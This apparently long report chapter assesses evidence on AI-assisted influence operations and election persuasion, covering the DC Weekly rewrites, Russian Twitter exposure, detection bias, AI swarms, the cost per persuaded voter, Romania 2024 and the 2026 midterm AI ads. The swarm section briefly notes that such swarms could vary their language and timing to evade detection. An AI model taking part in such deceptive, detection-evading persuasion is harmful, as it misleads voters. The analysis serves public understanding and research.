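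Wack and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. The topic scores in the table are a language model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article fitted the description.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, compared with the busier period before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Diversity of topics (entropy, higher means more varied) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
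| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The site had been publishing less in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the new output with the busier period before that, which gives a more cautious figure. The topic scores compare June with October, when the war between Israel and Hamas had just begun. Guns and crime still appeared more often after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else in September, such as hiring more staff.

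To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles persuaded slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers of the two sets rated the site about equally credible, differing by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The older articles were copied from established outlets, so the AI rewrites roughly matched professional writing while the site more than doubled its output.

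This is good evidence about production, but the participants were paid to read the articles, and the study does not measure how many people read DC Weekly. The site's AI rewrites were also less successful than a false story it helped to spread, that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, including members of the US Congress. The researchers think the rewritten articles served mainly to make such inventions look like the work of a real newspaper. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, similarly accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

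### From Russian tweets to American votes

The best attempt to link an operation's traces to people's opinions predates generative AI. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans, mostly in support of Donald Trump. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined Twitter data with a survey by the polling company YouGov, which questioned 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April 2016 and the election. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's own lists to identify those from Russian accounts.

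The researchers estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feed over eight months, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so exposure was heaviest among people who probably already favoured Trump.

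Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more over the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight policy issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. For all but one of 18 outcomes on issues and polarization, the data rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is loose enough that the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.034, the size found in the eight weeks of hidden chatbot persuasion described earlier.

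The estimate for votes is tighter. Compared with no exposure at all, the Russian posts went with a change of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards. Trump won Wisconsin, a state Hillary Clinton badly needed, by 0.77 points. The two numbers look alarmingly similar, but they are not directly comparable. Someone who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so 0.78 points of switching would move the margin by 1.56 points. On the other hand, the figure applies only to Twitter users, about 21% of American adults. Across the whole electorate it comes to about a third of a point:

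2 × 0.78 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33 points

This is a bound in the sense of the first section. It holds only if exposure and voting among Wisconsin's Twitter users resembled the national pattern and the posts did not affect anyone outside Twitter. The largest assumption is that people with many Russian posts in their feeds would otherwise have changed their views much like everyone else. Exposure to the posts was not randomly assigned, and the researchers say their results cannot establish cause and effect.

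The researchers could also see only which posts would have appeared in a feed, not which ones people read. They covered one platform, did not analyse images or videos, and relied on Twitter to identify the Russian accounts. One per cent of the sample is only about 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of heavy exposure. It did not measure the effects of Russia's hacking and leaking of emails, or of Americans' later belief that Russia had swung the election.

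Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite the same study but read it as showing the limits of human labour. The agency had to pay people to write every post, whereas an AI system could produce far more posts and adjust them constantly. That might increase quantity, but it would not obviously make exposure less concentrated, because most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow. To reach undecided voters, an AI system would have to get its posts into different feeds.

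### What the record leaves out

Nearly everything known about AI-assisted influence operations comes from the ones that were caught. Careless operators are probably easier to catch, which would make the average operation look less capable than it is. Large operations are also easier to catch, which could have the opposite effect. Nobody can say which effect is stronger without knowing how many operations escape detection.

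Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI investigated the Godsin articles after a tip from Meta, which removed the Facebook pages. The operator also used Google's Gemini for images. When operators run an open model on their own computers, as the Chinese police unit reportedly did, no AI company sees the prompts.

Companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel activity the company has found, not typical misuse. Commercial interest may also affect the choice. OpenAI devoted a whole report to two campaigns that seem to have gained little authentic engagement. One attacked American data centres, and OpenAI linked the other to accounts spreading false claims about ChatGPT. The report may well be accurate, but OpenAI evidently did not choose the campaigns for their reach.

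This makes trends in the number of cases almost meaningless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) contained ten cases of all kinds and the report of February 2026 contained seven, but that does not mean misuse fell by 30%. If 100 operations run every year and investigators improve from catching 10% to catching 20%, the published total doubles while the threat stays the same. The total can also fall because there are fewer investigators. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations. A drop in discoveries after those cuts would not show that there were fewer operations.

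The numbers within each case have problems too. In the "Nine-emdash Line" operation, OpenAI found that posts often drew replies and reposts only from other accounts in the same network. An outsider who counted these as public interest would be measuring the operation's own activity. Operators' internal reports are more revealing but need even more caution, since an employee reporting to a superior has reason to exaggerate.

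Companies could in principle estimate the total number of influence operations, including undetected ones, with a method biologists use to count fish. Biologists mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. If one company found 20 operations, another found 30, and ten were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 30 ÷ 10 = 60. But the method assumes that the two searches are independent, and companies share tips, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. To correct for this, they would have to record which cases each had found without a tip from the other. Even then, the estimate would leave out any operation that neither could have detected.

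### Simulated crowds

Detection matters even more for malicious AI swarms, the form of AI persuasion that worries some researchers most. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, define such a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal while varying what they say, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision, and can operate across platforms.

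A major concern about swarms of AI agents is that they could fake a consensus. People judge what is normal, and partly what is true, by how many others seem to believe it. This is sensible when the others have made up their minds independently, because each person's judgement then adds information. A hundred agents under one operator look like a crowd but add no information beyond what the operator alone could provide. If the agents also posed as members of different communities, readers might conclude that people who normally disagree now agreed.

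The chatbot experiments did not test this mechanism, because each participant dealt with one persuader at a time. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and expect them to depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. They also mention developments that could limit the damage, such as a move to smaller online communities and greater reliance on established news outlets.

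In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) state that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect combinations of people and AI to come first. The Rudnev campaign was already such a combination. People wrote the instructions and set daily quotas for posts, and AI generated articles and then comments on them for other accounts to post, to make the defence of one prisoner look like a popular cause. The campaign had almost no real audience.

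The individual components look more plausible than the whole. The AI accounts in the Reddit experiment passed as people for four months and built a reputation, although a researcher checked every comment. In recent experiments cited by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, small open models on ordinary hardware made it faster and cheaper to write short political posts for invented characters. Nobody has tested such models in a real campaign.

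Like other influence operations, a swarm would be limited by how many people it can reach. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so a swarm there could directly reach little more than a third of the population. But those internet users include many journalists, officials and politicians, who might mistake the swarm for real public opinion and repeat its message on the radio.

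The lack of documented swarms is some evidence that none has operated at scale on ChatGPT or Claude, because a swarm there would send a huge number of related prompts to a company that looks for such patterns. It is much weaker evidence about swarms on privately run open models. Investigators would have to find those from their posts alone, and current methods mostly look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. A well-designed swarm would vary its language and timing to avoid that similarity.

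## Estimating effects on elections

Even a complete record of an influence operation would not show how many votes it changed. To estimate that, researchers can multiply an effect measured in experiments by the number of people who might be exposed. They can also start from an election result and try to separate AI's contribution from everything else that affected it.

### What a persuaded voter costs

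Chen and colleagues asked whether a campaign with a fixed budget would win over more voters with a chatbot or with ordinary advertising. They ran two survey experiments and then tested how much it costs to get people to talk with a chatbot.

The first experiment, in December 2024, involved 5,198 people on Prolific. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or a human.

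The second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and replaced the long video with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. It covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no consistent advantage over the advertisements, which did slightly better on one of the two combined measures.

If both methods work equally well on people who are paying attention, the cheaper one is whichever gets their attention for less money. The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, repeated this with an offer of $1 for taking part, and worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific. They assumed that every 100 conversations would produce five lasting supporters, because support for the tuition policy initially rose 13 points in the first experiment and about five points of that rise remained at the follow-up.

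The researchers could not assume the same for advertisements, since someone waiting for a YouTube video to start is less attentive than a paid participant. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, the lowest 1% and the highest 60%. They used 1%, which means one persuaded voter for every 2,000 viewings.

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated voters persuaded at scale |
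|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000, from 42 million viewers in a month |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | No estimate |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000, from 130 million adults shown the offer |
| Chatbot, Prolific members | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500, from 110,000 members |

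The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, with a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

In the comparison, the advertisement keeps 1% of its survey effect, while the chatbot keeps all of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call the calculation a bounding exercise. They chose 1%, the lowest figure, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But the result depends almost entirely on that choice. At $50 per thousand viewings, advertisements become cheaper than the cheapest chatbot method once they keep slightly more than 2% of their survey effect. At the experts' median of 14%, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbot conversations also kept 14% of their effect, they would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded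 voter.

The price of advertising is uncertain too. Campaign professionals reported the $50 figure from the 2024 election, while Google's figures range from $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, even the 1% assumption gives a cost of only $5 to $16.

The chatbot figures also have problems. The $53 estimate includes everyone who typed at least one message. It rises to about $73 if only people who typed two or more are included, and the median participant in the experiments took four turns. The "persuaded voters" are people who came to support a tuition policy. The paper calls them votes, but a person can change their mind about tuition and still vote for the same party.

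Better models would lower the cost. In the later benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than a human video on the same tuition policy. If that advantage lasted as long as the original effect, the range would fall to $32–$49. This saving is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

### Finding people to talk to

Chen and colleagues conclude that advertising is much easier to scale up. Prolific has too few members to matter in a national election, and fewer than 1% of the people who saw the $1 offer on Meta wrote two messages. But by their figures, the Meta offer would persuade 0.44 voters per thousand people who saw it, and the YouTube advertisement 0.5. Advertising has a large advantage only if it keeps more than 1% of its survey effect. If it kept 14%, the month of YouTube advertisements would persuade 294,000 people, compared with 21,000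 at 1%.

Voters may also dislike being contacted by AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the US and the UK who considered AI risky found AI outreach especially unacceptable and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. Campaigns are still using chatbots to talk with voters, and Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots may give false information or make promises that the campaign does not endorse.

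Campaigns could also try to influence the chatbots that voters already use. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the left-wing group Run for Something launched a platform that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite. A campaign that succeeded would not have to recruit anybody, so the costs in the table would not apply, but it would have much less control over what the chatbot said.

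The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* gives a general argument for considering reach first. The most widely seen content can reach dozens or even hundreds of times the usual audience, while the best messages are seldom more persuasive than an average one by nearly as large a factor. A fairly ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually change more minds than a brilliant one with a typical audience.

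In the evidence from earlier sections, reach varied far more than persuasiveness. The six tweets that OpenAI traced to the Rybar network drew between 57 and more than 150,000 views, so the most viewed tweet had over 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed. In the largest survey experiment, the most persuasive commercial model was only 37% more persuasive than the least persuasive one.

The argument works best for messages in the same format. Chen and colleagues assume that a conversation is a hundred times more persuasive than one viewing of an advertisement, so persuasiveness can vary as much as reach when the format changes. Persuasiveness and reach are also not independent, because the most persuasive formats require the most effort from the audience.

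### A calculation for ten million voters

A simple formula combines these quantities:

voters switched = electorate × reach × conditional effect on vote choice × persistence

Suppose a country has ten million voters and persuasive AI reaches between 1% and 30% of them. Suppose also that it changes the votes of 1% to 5% of the people it reaches, and that 30% to 60% of that effect lasts until election day.

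| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Conditional effect on vote choice | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
| Persistence | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Voters switched | 300 | 4,000 | 90,000 |
| Change in the margin between two candidates | 0.006 points | 0.08 points | 1.8 points |

The high result is 300 times the low one. Reach contributes a factor of 30, the conditional effect a factor of five and persistence a factor of two. Knowing the reach exactly would narrow the range to tenfold, while knowing both the other factors exactly would still leave it at thirtyfold. Most research so far has studied the conditional effect.

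Estimates of reach are imprecise because surveys measure contact with AI, which is much more common than contact with AI that argues for a candidate. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Xinhua reports on a survey for a foundation run by American political consultants, in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary. A company that slanted a popular chatbot or search engine could therefore have a reach of 30%. A campaign that had to recruit people for conversations would probably struggle to get beyond 1%.

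The low end of the range for the effect on vote choice is near the effect of political advertising, which is below one percentage point. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot. An effect of five points would require a less familiar contest or undecided voters.

How much of an effect persists depends on what is measured as well as how much time has passed. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the effect on the combined scale remained after five weeks, but only about 38% of the effect on the share of people supporting the tuition policy. The formula also assumes that each person is persuaded once, though voters may hear the same message many times, and nobody knows how much to add for repetition. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion*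 that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also calculated that detecting the accumulated effect of several articles or clips would require an unrealistic number of participants.

The high scenario is less likely than it looks because its values would not normally occur together. A company can reach 30% of voters by having its chatbot slip in an occasional remark, but in the eight-week field experiment such remarks had only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A reach of 30%, an effect of one percentage point and persistence of 0.6 give 18,000 voters. To get 90,000, the company would need millions of people to listen to a full argument from its chatbot without objecting.

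### From switched voters to a different winner

A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, but persuading someone who then doesn't vote has no effect on it. Getting a supporter to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home changes the margin by one vote, as does discouraging an opponent's supporter from voting. Phone calls before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024 used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to try to discourage people from voting.

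This makes turnout important, but the formula omits it. In the petition experiments described earlier, a chatbot could get existing supporters to act without changing many opinions. If the same were true of voting, a campaign might gain more from mobilizing supporters than from converting opponents, even though mobilizing a supporter shifts the margin by one vote and converting an opponent shifts it by two. But voting can take much longer than signing an online petition, so the petition results are a poor basis for estimating effects on turnout.

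Opposing campaigns would reduce the net effect. Suppose one side reaches 10% of the ten million voters and the other reaches 8%, each with an effect of two points and persistence of 0.4. The first side persuades 8,000 voters and the second persuades 6,400, for a net gain of 1,600. AI has still changed 14,400 votes, so it can influence many individuals while having little effect on the result. The effects might also interact, because people who hear both sides may discount each of them.

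The effect on an election also depends on where the voters live. Ninety thousand switched votes spread evenly across safe districts would not change who is elected, but a few hundred in a single close district could. American presidential elections are similar, because most states are not close enough for a small shift to change who wins them.

### Why a result explains so little

Starting from a real election result does not require assuming values for reach and persistence, because the result already reflects both. But the result also reflects the economy, the candidates, the news and every other campaign, and there is no control group to separate their effects from those of AI persuasion.

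Researchers have occasionally got round this problem with older media. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies introduced Fox News in some American towns and not in others, so the towns without the channel provided an approximate counterfactual. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared how the vote changed in the two groups and found that the channel had raised the Republican share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

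Chatbots became available almost everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare election results in places that had them with results in places that didn't. Comparing people who use chatbots a lot with people who don't is also unreliable, because the two groups differ in age, education and interest in politics. An outage or a temporary ban in one region shortly before an election might help, but the effect would have to be large to stand out from ordinary differences between regions. An AI company could create a proper comparison by randomly varying its chatbot's behaviour between districts, but it would be experimenting on a real election without the voters' consent.

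### Romania, 2024

A Romanian court came closer than any other to deciding that a digital campaign had changed an election. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been in single digits in most polls a few weeks earlier, won the first round of the presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

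The evidence about the campaign came mostly from intelligence documents that the government declassified on 4 December. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments of $381,000 from one TikTok user to people who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The documents compared these methods with Russian operations elsewhere but did not prove that Russia had run the campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him.

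There was good evidence of coordinated promotion and undeclared money, but much weaker evidence of who was behind it. None of it showed how many people had changed their vote, but the court did not need that number to conclude that the candidates had not competed on equal terms. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases, where irregularities may have affected the result. It also warned against relying on classified intelligence alone, and said that violations in online campaigning are hard to prove.

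The official results at least show how large the campaign's effect would have had to be to put Georgescu in the runoff. He received 2,120,401 votes, Elena Lasconi 1,772,500 and Marcel Ciolacu 1,769,760. The top two advanced, so he would have missed the runoff only if both rivals had overtaken him. If the voters he gained from the campaign would otherwise have split almost evenly between those two, about 233,000 of them, or a ninth of his total, would have been enough to put him through. If they would have voted for other candidates or stayed at home, it would have taken about 351,000, or a sixth.

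That is at least 2.5% of everyone who cast a valid vote. Under the formula above, reaching that figure would take a five-point effect on half of all voters, with no fading. The TikTok campaign could still have been decisive, because the formula's values come largely from contests between well-known candidates, and many Romanians had barely heard of Georgescu. Learning that an appealing candidate exists can change a vote far more easily than hearing one more argument about a familiar one, especially with a dozen other names on the ballot.

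The rerun in May 2025 provides some evidence that voters wanted such a candidate anyway. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in the first round before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan. But anger about the annulment may have added to Simion's vote.

AI's role is the least clear part of the case. In its ruling, the court mentioned the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but it gave no example of AI-made content and did not explain what the AI had done. The documented methods were coordinated accounts, paid influencers and exploitation of TikTok's recommendation system. That system is a form of AI, but it chooses which videos to show and does not write arguments. Romania is therefore weak evidence about persuasion by language models.

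### What reviewers found after 2024

More than half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. Before that year, many commentators predicted a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation during the UK general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. After the US presidential election, their report *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result, but also found that data on voters' reactions were too limited to settle the question.

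Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined a larger collection, all 78 cases in a database kept by the magazine *WIRED*, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University). Half of the cases had no deceptive purpose, and some of these helped a candidate address voters in another language. For each deceptive case, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

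If a campaign could have made the same fake without AI for $300, then even a fake that changed votes would not show that AI had changed them. This argument is weaker for large quantities. At $300 each, ten thousand personalized videos would cost $3 million, and nobody can hire enough people to hold a million private conversations.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, another essay for the Knight Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) argued more broadly that predictions had overestimated AI's effects on elections, partly because mass persuasion is difficult and new content has to compete for limited attention. Misinformation was already plentiful before generative AI, so adding more would not necessarily lead people to see more of it.

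These reviews showed that the most dramatic predictions for 2024 were wrong, but provided little evidence about small effects. Counting viral deepfakes is a poor way to detect persuasion in private conversations, which leaves no public trace for fact-checkers to find. Far fewer people used chatbots for political information in 2024 than do now.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

By the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were using AI openly and on a much larger scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. By May 2026, it had identified 33 such advertisements in that year's campaigns, with about $20 million spent on them. The total had reached 164 advertisements and almost $80 million by early September (Wesleyan Media Project,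 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*), and 220 advertisements and more than $137 million by 11 October (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The final figure was $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

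The project finds these advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff, who look for signs of AI. Most of the advertisements carry no disclaimer, so the project calls its total an undercount, and some of the growth could reflect better detection. The total can also overstate AI's role, because it includes the full cost of showing any advertisement made partly with AI, even if the AI only replaced stock footage.

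The amount spent is a poor guide to how many votes changed. Dividing $187 million by the $100 per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated for advertising gives almost 1.9 million people, enough to change many results. But at $50 per thousand viewings, $187 million buys 3.7 billion viewings, or about twenty for every registered voter. The $100 estimate counts each viewing as if it reached a new person, and the twentieth viewing is unlikely to persuade as many people as the first. Most importantly, campaigns would have spent much of this money on other advertisements if AI had not existed. AI's own contribution is the difference in effect between the advertisements they showed and the ones they would have shown instead, which could be close to zero, or negative if voters dislike AI-made images.

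The results have encouraged scepticism about the effect of AI advertising. In an NPR report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) describes how Republicans lost heavily despite leading in AI advertising. The Democrat James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. His opponent, Ken Paxton, had run an advertisement in which an AI-made Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender.

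These results show that AI advertisements do not reliably win elections, but they cannot show that the advertisements had no effect. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election, and Paxton might have lost by a larger or smaller margin without the deepfake. Likewise, a Republican victory would not have proved that AI advertising works.

Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertisements (Javaid, 2026). *Postmortem of AI ads*, the NPR report, adds that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help to aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. In the survey experiments, however, personal information increased a chatbot's effect by less than half a point on average, so better targeting may help less than its sellers hope.

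Chatbots' answers to ordinary questions could have affected the midterms too. Bode and Groome describe a conference held days before the vote, where Kevin Greene of Princeton University presented his tests of chatbots and AI search summaries on practical questions about voting, such as when and where to vote and who is eligible. The answers were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, but less often when the question was in Spanish. If 8% of voters each asked one such question and 5% to 8% of the answers were wrong, between 0.4% and 0.64% of voters would have received a wrong answer. Fewer still would have missed their chance to vote, because many of the errors would have been harmless and some people would have checked. But unlike most persuasion, these errors could reduce one group's turnout more than another's without anyone intending it.

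### Small effects and close elections

Several kinds of evidence suggest that AI persuasion would have small effects on elections. In the field experiments described earlier, the estimated average effect of campaign contact on vote choice was about zero. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, describes vote choice and party loyalty as among the attitudes that are often hardest to change, and opinions on less prominent policies as more flexible. Most of the large chatbot effects were on opinions about these less prominent policies. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the researcher Lisa Argyle points out that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own. People who feel this way may still vote for the same candidate as before.

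Some elections, though, are decided by very few votes. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. Only 269 voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. With the formula's middle values for effect and persistence, a chatbot would have needed to reach about 0.6% of Florida's voters to change that many votes. But in an election that close, the weather, the design of a ballot paper or an opposing campaign of the same size could also have been decisive.

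Poland's presidential runoff in June 2025 is a more typical close result. Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by 1.8 percentage points, so 0.9% of voters would have had to switch to change the outcome. With the middle values, even a chatbot that reached every voter would have switched slightly too few. With the high values, it would have needed to reach about 30% of voters. There is some reason to consider the high values for Poland, because chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments moved supporters of the other side more than twice as far there as in the United States. According to Science News, this suggests that chatbots could tip elections in which people are undecided.

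Campaigns cannot know in advance which elections will be this close, so the risk is better expressed as a probability. Suppose that without AI, a candidate's final margin is equally likely to be anywhere from ten points behind to ten points ahead. A shift of 0.08 points in the candidate's favour, the middle scenario, would then change the winner in 0.4% of elections, and a shift of 1.8 points would change it in 9%. In the low scenario, the chance is 0.03%, or about one election in 3,300. These probabilities are illustrative and depend on the assumed spread of margins, but an effect too small for any study to detect could still change some results across many elections.

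In forty competitive contests of this kind, an average of 0.16 results would change in the middle scenario and 3.6 in the high scenario. If dozens of rival campaigns each used AI, the changes would partly cancel out because they would favour different parties. But a company that slanted a widely used chatbot would push every contest in the same direction, and a few changed seats can decide which party controls a legislature.

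## Polarization and trust in institutions

AI's effect on polarization and trust in institutions is harder to measure than its effect on an election, which has a known date and an official count. Researchers have to use surveys to find out how much supporters of opposing parties dislike each other and how far people trust courts, newspapers and election officials. The answers change slowly and for many reasons at once. AI might also affect people who have never used a chatbot, because they live among people who have.

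### A thermometer for hostility

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties. It differs from disagreement about policy, since people can want different tax rates and still get on well. Many surveys measure it by having people rate the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Others ask whether people would mind having one as a friend, neighbour or in-law. *Estimating affective polarization on a social network* treats hostility and social distance as separate components, and a technology that worsened one might not affect the other.

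A large change on the feeling thermometer may have little to do with the harm people fear. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes a four-minute brewery advertisement in which strangers with opposing views build a bar counter together and then choose to talk over a beer. In an earlier study, watching it reduced partisan animosity by about half a standard deviation but did not substantially change antidemocratic attitudes. Someone who feels warmer towards opponents may be just as willing to see their own party ignore a court ruling.

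Polarization also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* followed Brazilians through the 2022 elections. Supporters of Lula and Bolsonaro disliked each other intensely before the campaign and about as much through the vote, but the dislike eased on both sides afterward. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the runoff, so someone simply comparing polarization before and after the release could have credited ChatGPT with the decline.

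Slow changes are hard to detect. If AI lowered trust in newspapers by half a percentage point a year, starting from about 50%, it would take almost nine years for the decline to exceed the margin of error, which is about 4.4 points for the difference between two polls of 1,000 people. Larger polls would detect the decline sooner, but they couldn't separate AI's effect from other causes.

Experiments can separate causes, but they rarely last long enough to measure the effects of repeated exposure. Baum and colleagues point out that people who regularly follow partisan media show larger shifts in attitudes and votes than experiments with a single article would predict. The gap may be due to repetition, or to self-selection, because people choose media that suit views they are already moving towards.

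### When the effect reaches the control group

Suppose 2,000 people rate the other party's supporters at 40 degrees on average. Researchers give a random half of them a chatbot that makes hostile remarks about that party, which directly lowers its users' ratings by two degrees. The users then repeat the remarks at work and online, and the angrier mood lowers everyone's ratings by another three degrees, including the control group's.

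| | Before | Direct effect | Effect of other people | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the chatbot | 40 | −2 | −3 | 35 |
| Control group | 40 | 0 | −3 | 37 |

If a chatbot cools its users' feelings by five degrees and everyone else's by three, the study reports an effect of only two degrees. The randomization worked, but the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the chatbot, because the chatbot affected that group too, which researchers call a spillover. A thousand users are too few to change a country's mood, but a real control group would live among millions of people who already use similar chatbots, and the comparison would miss those users' influence in the same way.

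The error could also hide a change in the opposite direction. If the chatbot's hostility provoked a successful public campaign for civility, the campaign alone might warm both groups by three degrees. The users would finish at 41 and the control group at 43. The study would again report two degrees of cooling, although both groups had become friendlier.

Researchers can measure some spillovers if they know who is connected to whom. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an earlier experiment on 61 million Facebook users, some of whom saw a message encouraging them to vote in the 2010 US congressional elections. The message led about 60,000 more recipients to vote, and another 280,000 people voted because a friend had received it. Comparing only recipients with non-recipients would have found less than a fifth of the total effect. The researchers found the rest by comparing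 recipients' friends with non-recipients' friends, and the indirect effect was limited to close friends. Neither this method nor randomizing whole towns works when an effect spreads through national news, because nobody is left unexposed.

### Leaving Facebook for six weeks

The best large experiments on technology and polarization are about social media. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a team of academics and its own researchers change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

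One experiment replaced the usual algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people then spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Neither this change nor a cut in reshared posts altered political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center podcast *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, featuring Andy Guess of Princeton University.

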